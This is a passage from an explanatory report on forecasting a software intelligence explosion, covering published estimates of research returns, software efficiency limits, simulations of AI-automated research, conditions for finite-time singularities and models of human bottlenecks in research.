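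The speed of the loop does depend on the separate values of λ and β. With *r* = 2 and a first doubling of three months, the successive doubling times add up to 30 months if λ is 0.3 and 12 months if λ is 0.8. Chan and colleagues report that *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back. But their estimates of λ averaged 1.40, which is probably too high for a fixed stock of chips. If λ were 0.6 and its ratio to β were unchanged, the same speed-up would take about 2.3 times as long.

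Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate of *r* with the main published ones. These include a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and estimates for language models and computer vision from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Davidson and Thomas Houlden made another estimate for their simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

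| Study | Central estimate of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1 to 4 | Several kinds of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | AI efficiency and the number of staff at AI laboratories |

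Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. The ranges given by Davidson and Houlden and by Eth and Davidson are based largely on judgement, while the others are statistical intervals.

Chess has the best data and the only central estimate of *r* below 1. Ratings of chess programs show how much they improved over time, whereas researchers in the other fields often have only an average growth rate for the whole period. But chess programs are a poor guide to research on language models. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, for which Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4.

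### What the estimates leave out

Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 applies to research with a growing stock of chips. Its upper end is consistent with a rough calculation for algorithms in general, whose efficiency rose by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States rose by about 7%. It also allows for gains in capability that measures of efficiency miss. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, which is the range to compare with the threshold in a software intelligence explosion.

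Ho and Whitfill counted published papers as a measure of research input. For language models, they used papers on natural language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, are a standard part of language models but owe much to work on computer vision. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff since late 2022. Combined, these inputs grew at about 1.15 a year (continuously compounded), while training efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an *r* of roughly 0.96, half their estimate from papers. This measure leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise *r*.

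Using training efficiency is also a problem because *A* in the equation L = C × A must measure how efficiently AI researchers *run*, and a method that makes training more efficient doesn't necessarily improve running efficiency by the same factor. Tadepalli therefore gives most weight to an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on difficult science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. That estimate comes from a small number of open models over less than two years, so Tadepalli combines it with three longer records of training efficiency. The weighted average is growth of 0.92 a year. Dividing that by the 0.86 growth in laboratory staff gives the *r* of 1.07.

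One of the four records differs greatly from the rest. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to larger models. Nearly all the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. The other changes improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 0.09 a year. Tadepalli's method would give an *r* of 0.1 from that record alone and almost 1.4 from the inference record alone. If past gains depended on ever larger training runs, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find far fewer gains.

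Growing compute affects the estimates in another way, because researchers used it to run more and larger experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at a leading laboratory and labour for one third. In a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas, only the labour share of research input grows when the number of AI researchers rises but the stock of chips doesn't. This lowers their estimates by a factor of three, to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for vision.

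Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a model that once needed a data centre can be trained on a laptop, the same chips can run many more experiments of that size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Given these arguments, a threefold reduction looks too large for some kinds of research, but they aren't enough to work out how large the reduction should be.

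### How Davidson and Houlden arrived at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for several of these problems one at a time:

1. They started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce more capable AI, which they value more than extra copies.
3. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools.
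4. They lowered it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer grow.
5. They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get larger and larger hardware on which to try new methods. OpenAI's measurements at a fixed level of performance showed efficiency doubling every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's data.
6. They lowered it to 1.2, because researchers will have found many of the easier improvements by 2030.

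The second step determines which side of the threshold the result falls on. Without it, the other adjustments give about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden based the step on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Whether the correction should raise or lower *r* is also open to dispute. Ho and Whitfill point out that more intelligent researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise *r*, but that intelligence has probably grown more slowly than effective compute, which would lower it.

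As a check, Davidson and Houlden made another estimate that counts only gains in how efficiently AI runs, not gains in capability. They got an *r* of 1 to 2 and concluded that *r* was still fairly likely to be above 1. But this estimate leaves out the three reductions in steps 4 to 6. If those apply equally here, the range falls to about 0.3 to 0.6.

The fourth step, which lowers the estimate by a quarter, may also be too small. Davidson and Houlden's own model treats labour as half of research input and experiment compute as the other half. If both grew at the same pace in the past, the model implies halving the estimate, which would make the final figure about 0.8. They justify the smaller cut by arguing that the most informative experiments use almost as much compute as the largest training runs, so past growth in compute did not allow researchers to run more of them. They also argue that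 improvements made after training depend less on large experiments.

These calculations show that the central estimate of 1.2 depends more on judgements about capability and experiments than on the historical record. They don't show that *r* is below 1, since the upward adjustments may be right or even too small. Davidson and Houlden's range is correspondingly wide, from a third of the central estimate to three times it, and implies about a 58% chance that *r* exceeds 1.

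### How much software could still improve

Even if *r* starts above 1, it can't stay there forever. No software could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a leading scientist, so at some level of efficiency further research would achieve nothing and *r* would be zero. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI able to automate AI research will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below that level in training efficiency.

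They begin by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP from birth to adulthood, and they assume that training the AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP. This makes the AI four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person, with an uncertainty range of two to six. They then guess how far a learning system could surpass the brain.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
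|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all of the training on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
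| Copies that share information directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item comes from the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens of data per parameter. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second, so by this rule it is far too large for the amount it learns from. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and some of the gain from training on more data may already be counted in the other rows. Multiplying all the rows gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, and Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because of possible double counting.

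The total is far beyond anything researchers have measured. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of models comparable to GPT-2 improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it didn't find a much larger gain over any period. The estimate could still be right, since researchers may have had no reason to keep improving such an old model. But the evidence for the upper half of the range consists almost entirely of guesses about the brain.

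In the simulation, the limit affects progress long before software reaches it, because *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, when training efficiency has improved about 70-fold. Returns could instead stay high until software is close to the limit, or collapse much earlier if later improvements need enormous experiments.

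### Simulating the first year

The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's supply of chips stays fixed, and no safety checks or legal reviews slow the research down. Davidson and Houlden assume this makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates of the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers, asked directly how much faster overall AI progress would be, gave an average answer of five times, which implies ten times for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times for software. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives 15 times, since having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast and having them think 30 times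 as fast multiplies that by 5.5. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

They estimate that software had recently been doubling every three months. A doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies. An eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. With their median values, the next doubling takes only 3% less time, because limited compute for experiments weakens the effect of extra labour. They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges, and measured how much overall AI progress software alone produced.

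| Progress at the recent pace | Probability within one year | Probability within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Software accounted for about half of recent progress, so achieving three years' worth of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. That is a thousandfold rise in effective compute. A millionfold rise, or six years' worth of overall progress, might let a developer go from 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed to 30 million working at 120 times human speed, with each also more capable. Davidson and Houlden base this illustration on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt.

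With the median values, the initial speed-up matters more than the acceleration that follows. Software progress starts at eight times its old pace and peaks less than a third above that, because *r* soon falls below 1. The feedback loop still makes a large difference by preventing an early slowdown. If the number of AI researchers stayed constant instead of growing with better software, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last. A forecaster can therefore expect several years' progress in one year without expecting a sustained explosion, but has to justify the initial speed-up.

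Ten years' progress in one year also requires software to start far from its limits. In the simulation, that much progress takes ten orders of magnitude of improvement, and in 40% of the runs software reaches its limit first. So even an enormous initial speed-up and a high *r* could not have raised the share of runs that achieve this from 18% to more than 60%. Thirty years' progress would take 30 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden consider out of reach without a major new approach to AI.

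### Training time and data

The simulation assumes that software improves continuously, but developers may have to train a new model to benefit from an improvement, and that can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Some improvements, such as better tools or short fine-tuning runs, don't require a new model.

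Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year stayed within a percentage point of the original result, so using some of the software gains to shorten training runs would slow progress only slightly. Davidson and Houlden assumed, however, that developers could keep shortening the runs, and Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far methods for doing so could go.

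A shortage of training data could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for AI that outperforms them. Developers increasingly address this by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check and training them on the successful attempts. Ho and Whitfill add that AI could filter existing data and write new problems, so software progress could continue even if most of it came from better data.

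This method suits AI research well, because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, it might have to wait for a slow and costly experiment. The loop could therefore make AI much better at AI research without equally large gains in other fields. Davidson and Houlden assume in their figures for years of progress that each doubling of effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in the past. They acknowledge that this may be too optimistic if developers have to spend much of their compute generating data.

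## Testing whether growth can reach a finite-time singularity

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, software efficiency in the feedback model reaches infinity after about 45 months. That date depends on two simplifications. The formula ties progress to a fixed power of *A*, and each improvement speeds up research as soon as it is found. Ord drops them one after the other. Growth faster than any exponential remains easy to get, but growth that reaches infinity at a finite date becomes much harder.

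### The convergence condition

Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level *A*, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up these times gives the date at which *A* reaches infinity:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth reaches a finite-time singularity if this integral is finite. If dA/dt = A² and *A* starts at 1, the integral is 1, so *A* reaches infinity after one unit of time. If dA/dt = A, which is exponential growth, the time needed to grow from 1 to *A* is ln A. This time increases without limit as *A* grows, so *A* never reaches infinity in a finite time.

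If f is a power of *A*, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that growth starting from 1 reaches infinity at time 10 if the exponent is 1.1, and at time 100 if it is 1.01. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls toward 1, and disappears when the exponent reaches 1.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity in finite time. If dA/dt = A ln A and *A* starts at *e*, then *A* grows as a double exponential, e^(e^t), which outpaces every exponential but is finite at every date. The time needed to reach level *A* is ln(ln A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper bound. If the logarithm is squared, so that dA/dt = A (ln A)², *A* reaches a singularity in finite time.

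The table gives the time that *A* takes to grow from *e* (about 2.7) to various levels.

| Growth rate f(A) | Time to 1 million | Time to 10¹² | Time to 10¹⁰⁰ | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.8 | 26.6 | 229 | Never |
| A ln A | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 | Never |
| A^1.1 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| A (ln A)² | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1 |

Growth at A ln A never becomes infinite, but it reaches every finite level in the table before growth at A^1.1, which has a finite-time singularity. The A^1.1 curve overtakes it only at about 10^3,700. Whether a model has a singularity can therefore be a very poor guide to how fast it grows over any range that matters.

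Ord suggests that A ln A could arise if *A* AI researchers learn from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of *A*. Multiplying the number of researchers by each one's contribution gives A ln A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil defended the same form in 2003, partly because he found infinite knowledge implausible. But any duplication of work or growing difficulty could push growth below this form, so Ord considers it a narrow possibility in continuous models.

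Kurzweil's own model is doubly exponential for a different reason, according to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Knowledge and technology reinforce each other, which alone would give exponential growth, and computing resources also grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that better technology should presumably make those resources grow faster too, which would give the model a singularity.

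Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) shows that adding more machines can have the same effect. Suppose that each computer's power rises in proportion to the world's knowledge, *W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computers' total power. With a fixed number of computers, knowledge grows exponentially. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to *W*, total power rises in proportion to *W*² and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time.

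### Why the length of each loop matters

All these equations assume that feedback is continuous, but developers may have to train a new model before an improvement speeds up research. Ord compares this delay to the one that occurs when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. A continuous equation works well enough for steps that short, but a step in AI development can last months.

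If every trip around the loop takes the same time, growth can't reach a singularity in finite time, however large the gains. Only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Suppose *A* starts at 10 and every three-month loop adds *A*² to it. After a year, *A* is about 2 × 10¹⁶. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A² with t measured in loops, reaches infinity after about nine days, a tenth of the way through the first loop.

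A fixed delay has the same effect in a continuous model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, took λ and β from Chan and colleagues and assumed that software initially doubles every 4.5 months. Without a delay, their equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months, which they offer as an illustration, not a forecast. They proved that any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research removes the singularity. Growth would still be very fast. With a three-month delay, the number of digits in *A* would eventually rise by about 39% every three months.

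A singularity is still possible if the loops keep getting shorter. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. His theorem says that growth in steps is singular if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in *A* add up to an infinite total.

If the loop times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make *A* infinite. If the gains add up to a finite total, *A* never rises above a certain level. If the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish before a finite date and carry *A* past every level.

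Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose that the first loop takes 12 months and the *n*th takes 12 ÷ *n*, so that the loops last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if each loop multiplies *A* by 2^A. If the *n*th loop instead takes 12 ÷ *n*² months, the loops take a total of 19.7 months. Growth is then singular even if the *n*th loop adds only 1 ÷ *n* to *A*. In that case, *A* would have risen by only about 14 after a million loops, half a minute before the singularity.

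The theorem also shows why doubling times can mislead. Suppose that every generation takes three months and that successive generations multiply *A* by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The time per doubling halves with each generation, from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. *A* rises about 33,000-fold in the first year and remains finite at every later date. Adding up the doubling times as if each doubling were one loop would wrongly predict that *A* becomes infinite after six months. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without a singularity, the default once a model includes the length of the loop.

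### Solomonoff's example with a shortest loop

Ord's simplest case of singular growth adapts a model from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). It assumes that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes 24 months. The systems then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that 6, and so on. The doubling times add up to 24 ÷ (1 − ½), or 48 months, at which point speed is infinite.

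Now suppose that no doubling can take less than half a month, because building and testing take at least that long. The first six doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or 47.25 months in all. The seventh would take 0.375 months without this limit, but takes 0.5, as does every later one. From then on, growth is exponential and doesn't reach a singularity in finite time. The table shows how the result changes with the minimum doubling time.

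| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings stop getting faster after | Improvement by month 48 | Improvement by month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Never | Infinite | Undefined |
| Half a month | 47.25 months | 128-fold | 2 billion-fold |
| 3 months | 45 months | 32-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 year | 36 months | 8-fold | 16-fold |

Growth does not reach a singularity in any of the last three rows, but the first of these rows describes an upheaval, while the last describes computers improving about as fast as chips do in a good decade. A forecaster has to estimate the minimum to tell which of these outcomes to expect.

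Solomonoff's original model is about the number of AI researchers rather than their speed. Computing costs halve every four years when only people do the research. A developer spends a fixed amount each year on artificial researchers, which speed up the fall in costs, so the next year's money buys more of them. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human field has, the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. If it buys a tenth as much, this takes 11.1 years, and if it buys a hundredth, 21.5 years. The model leaves out duplicated work and growing difficulty (λ = 1 and β = 0). Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but expected at least 100-fold growth in the 11-year case.

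### How short AI's loops can get

Ord's examples of AI feedback loops take from seconds to decades. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training a model, takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly puts the longest delays in chip production, which needs new factories, and the shortest in software.

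Experiments on small models are also quick. Each GPU in SkyPilot's test finished an experiment roughly every eight minutes, but the gains soon shrank. Ord expects gains from scaffolds to shrink too, because an agent that keeps redesigning its tools without changing the underlying model will probably run out of improvements soon. A forecaster should therefore not use the shortest loop as the generation time for the whole process. If most lasting progress requires a new model, the time it takes to train one matters more.

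Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies that delay in two ways and calls the results rough. At the time, training a leading model took about three months, and frontier models came one to two years apart.

The first method is to estimate how many times software must double before progress becomes twice as fast. The central estimate is five without retraining. With retraining, developers also have to halve the length of a training run, which they can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to train faster instead of to train a better model. This raises the total to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining would raise the total from one doubling to two in an extreme case, and from 10 to 11 with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5.

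On this account, retraining delays acceleration but doesn't stop it. However, the argument works only while training runs can keep getting shorter. Eth and Davidson, also writing for Forethought, suggest that the length of training runs could eventually approach zero, whereas Ord thinks each kind of loop probably has a minimum length.

A rough calculation shows when such a minimum would start to matter. Cutting a training run from three months to one week takes 3.7 halvings. At six doublings of software per halving, software would have to improve about 4.5 million-fold to reach one week and about 500 billion-fold to reach one day. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit of training efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research. Software could therefore run out of improvements before training runs get as short as a week.

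The second method is a spreadsheet simulation that starts with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. It compares a world where every improvement takes effect immediately with one where developers split their compute between research and continual retraining.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
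|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer under the first method. The delay is longer because the simulation starts with long training runs, as might happen if a sudden breakthrough brought full automation. Under the first method, developers have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins or developers find large gains that don't need retraining, such as better tools.

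The simulation's dates for infinity also depend on its assumption that the AI improves continuously, as if each day's training immediately improved the researchers. If new models instead arrived one at a time and every training run took at least some minimum time, growth would not reach infinity in finite time, and the table would have no dates. The table is better evidence about how much retraining slows the early acceleration than about when, or whether, anything becomes infinite.

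### What would become infinite

A singularity in the software model would mean unlimited labour from a fixed stock of chips. Ord distinguishes this labour explosion from an intelligence explosion. An unlimited number of copies might still fail at work that no single copy can do. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current methods succeed in fields where there is no clean way to check an answer.

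This objection is almost as old as the popular form of the argument. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (1996) quoted Yudkowsky's claim that computer power would go to infinity four years after computer researchers reached human equivalence, and replied that computer power does not equal smartness. In the afterthoughts to his paper, Solomonoff instead expected a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than separate people can. If he was right, a model that counts researchers understates the growth in what they can do.

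A forecaster can look for a singularity in either effective compute or an index that rises with its logarithm, because if a quantity reaches infinity at some date, its logarithm does too on the same date.

Some measures, however, can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI makes one mistake every 10 hours on average, then one every 100 hours, and finally none. Its average time between mistakes goes to infinity, while its success rate on one-hour tasks only rises from about 90% to 99% to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which rates AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the AI could still be poor at learning new skills or creative work.

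### What a forecast loses without the singularity

The path Ord considers most plausible has four phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, provided that each loop still improves AI by the same proportion. If each loop adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and levels off.

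Progress might stop before the limit of intelligence itself, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or when the AI lacks training data for certain skills. The growing complexity of the system could stop it even earlier. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and a forecaster can't assume that the resulting AI reasons perfectly.

A forecaster who accepts this picture can no longer predict a date for the singularity, but that date was less useful than it looked. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, population had already departed from the curve by the 1970s. Like Ord, he thinks such models can still be useful, as theories of gravity are despite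 their singularities. He judges the models mainly by how well they fit the past and present.

Even if growth followed the singular equation, the date of the singularity would be hard to predict. Li and colleagues modelled research as a series of improvements that arrive at random times. In their model, if a forecaster who knows every parameter is uncertain about the remaining time by 30% two years before the singularity, the uncertainty will still be 30% of the remaining time one month before it.

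Forecasters also can't diagnose an explosion from a short run of data. If *A* grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, its growth rate would be rising, but if that pattern continued, *A* would grow to roughly e^(0.05t²) times its starting value after *t* months, which is never infinite. Estimates of *r* above 1 are evidence of acceleration only over the range that researchers have measured, because later growth could be slower or faster. Ord therefore proposes that developers track the generation time directly, and suggests that governments might require them to report it for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

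Change would still be rapid with a minimum doubling time of half a month, since Solomonoff's example would improve 17 million-fold a year. Progress can also be dangerous without continued acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate, but safety research and public institutions would have only that year to respond.

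## Adding the limits set by unautomated tasks and scarce compute

The feedback equation L = C × A assumes that AI does all of the research and always has enough chips for experiments. Both assumptions may be false for much of a takeoff, because people will still do part of the work and a growing number of AI researchers will have to share the same chips. How much these limits slow progress depends on whether a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another.

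### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. A bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame, whatever they cost, so its σ is zero. If it runs out of frames, more wheels won't let it make more bicycles. A power station that can burn either gas or oil has a very high σ, because it can switch to whichever is cheaper.

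Suppose that research is half coding and half judging results. AI multiplies the amount of coding, while people do as much judging as before. If both amounts start at 1, the standard formula for research output is:

output = (½ × coding^ρ + ½ × judging^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the coding | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
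| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.61 | 2.1× | 2.7× | 2.9× | 3.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | 330× | No limit |

When σ is below 1, coding and judgement are complements, and whichever is scarce caps output. At σ = 0.61, going from 100 times the coding to an unlimited amount adds almost nothing to output, because researchers are waiting for someone to judge the results. Economists call this a Baumol effect. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough coding can make up for any shortage of judgement.

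The size of the ceiling also depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The number of copies the chips can run covers only one of these factors, so a forecast also needs estimates of the other two.

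### Tadepalli's model of capability and efficiency

Tadepalli built a model around this problem in October 2026. Like other critics of the standard research formula, Tadepalli doubts that enough average researchers could match an exceptional one, and therefore splits AI progress into two parts:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the amount of research work that AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

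In the model, AI learning to do a task better with the same resources counts as a gain in efficiency. Quality and quantity are therefore still interchangeable within a task, but adding copies doesn't help with a task the AI cannot do.

The number of human researchers, *H*, and the stock of chips for running AI researchers are both fixed. *X* is the amount of work the AI can supply, in researcher-equivalents, and rises in proportion to efficiency. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, and people concentrate on the rest, total research capacity is:

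R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Once AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread thinly across them, people go back to helping with some of the automated tasks, and capacity becomes H + X. The table shows the model's results for a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, using σ = 0.61, and compares the laboratory's research capacity with that of the researchers alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10,000 researcher-equivalents | 100,000 researcher-equivalents | Unlimited AI labour |
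|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3× | 5.5× | 5.9× |
| 80% | 9.9× | 33× | 62× |
| 95% | 11× | 91× | 2,170× |
| 100% | 11× | 101× | No limit |

Large gains in capacity require both more efficient AI and the automation of more tasks. If AI can do only half of the tasks, making it more efficient raises capacity from 4.3 to at most 5.9 times the human level. If efficiency stays at 10,000 researcher-equivalents, automating every remaining task raises capacity from 4.3 to at most 11 times the human level.

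The ceiling in the last column is (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ)). At σ = 0 this becomes 1 ÷ (1 − α), so automating 80% of the work makes research at most five times as fast. The earlier example of partial automation, in which AI does its share almost instantly, follows this rule. At σ = 0.61, automating the same 80% could make research up to 62 times as fast, because plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work.

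### Why an explosion needs both

Progress can accelerate only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of research. Capacity can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, H + X, or the limit set by the tasks that people still have to do. If either limit rises too slowly, progress can't keep accelerating.

Suppose that only efficiency improves quickly. The number of AI researchers soars, but they wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do, so progress depends on a fixed number of people.

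Suppose instead that only capability improves quickly. AI takes over one task after another, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to growth in the population of AI researchers. In the standard economic model, a constant population can't sustain even exponential growth, because each discovery makes the next one harder.

Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as returns. If a 1% rise in the level of technology makes AI *η*% more efficient and reduces the human share of tasks by *μ*%, then:

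efficiency returns = λ × η ÷ β

capability returns = λ × μ ÷ [(1 − σ) × β]

Efficiency returns are *r* applied to the efficiency of running AI. In the model, a software intelligence explosion occurs if and only if both returns are above 1. The lower of the two determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates or slows down.

In the model, people's share of the work keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With 1% of tasks left for people and σ = 0.61, the ceiling on total capacity is about 134,000 times the capacity of the people alone. How fast the human share shrinks therefore matters more than whether it ever disappears.

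The conditions describe long-run growth, so research can speed up for a while even if one of them fails. In the table, a laboratory with 100,000 researcher-equivalents does about six times as much research when the share of tasks done by AI rises from 50% to 80%, with no gain in efficiency. A forecaster could easily mistake this acceleration for the start of an explosion.

### From time horizons to a share of tasks

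Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates how quickly the automated share grows from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI completes half of the time. The conversion relies on four assumptions:

1. The time a person needs for a task measures how difficult it is for AI.
2. AI can do every task up to a certain length and none above it.
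3. Each task counts in proportion to the working hours it takes.
4. Among long tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than *T* falls in proportion to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail.

If AI can do tasks of up to eight hours, the human share of the work is the share of working hours spent on longer tasks. Tadepalli estimates *k* at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that people still do. If people were doing 40% of research, three doublings would reduce their share to 16%, then 6.5%, then 2.6%.

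The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a continuously compounded rate of 1.93 a year. Part of that came from growing training compute, which a software intelligence explosion would have to do without. Tadepalli attributes 45.8% of it to software. The measure of research input is again laboratory staff, which grew at 0.86 a year. The capability returns are therefore:

(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

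The 0.39 is 1 − σ. No direct estimate of σ exists for research tasks, so Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI. Even at σ = 0, with every task indispensable, the capability returns would be about 1.35.

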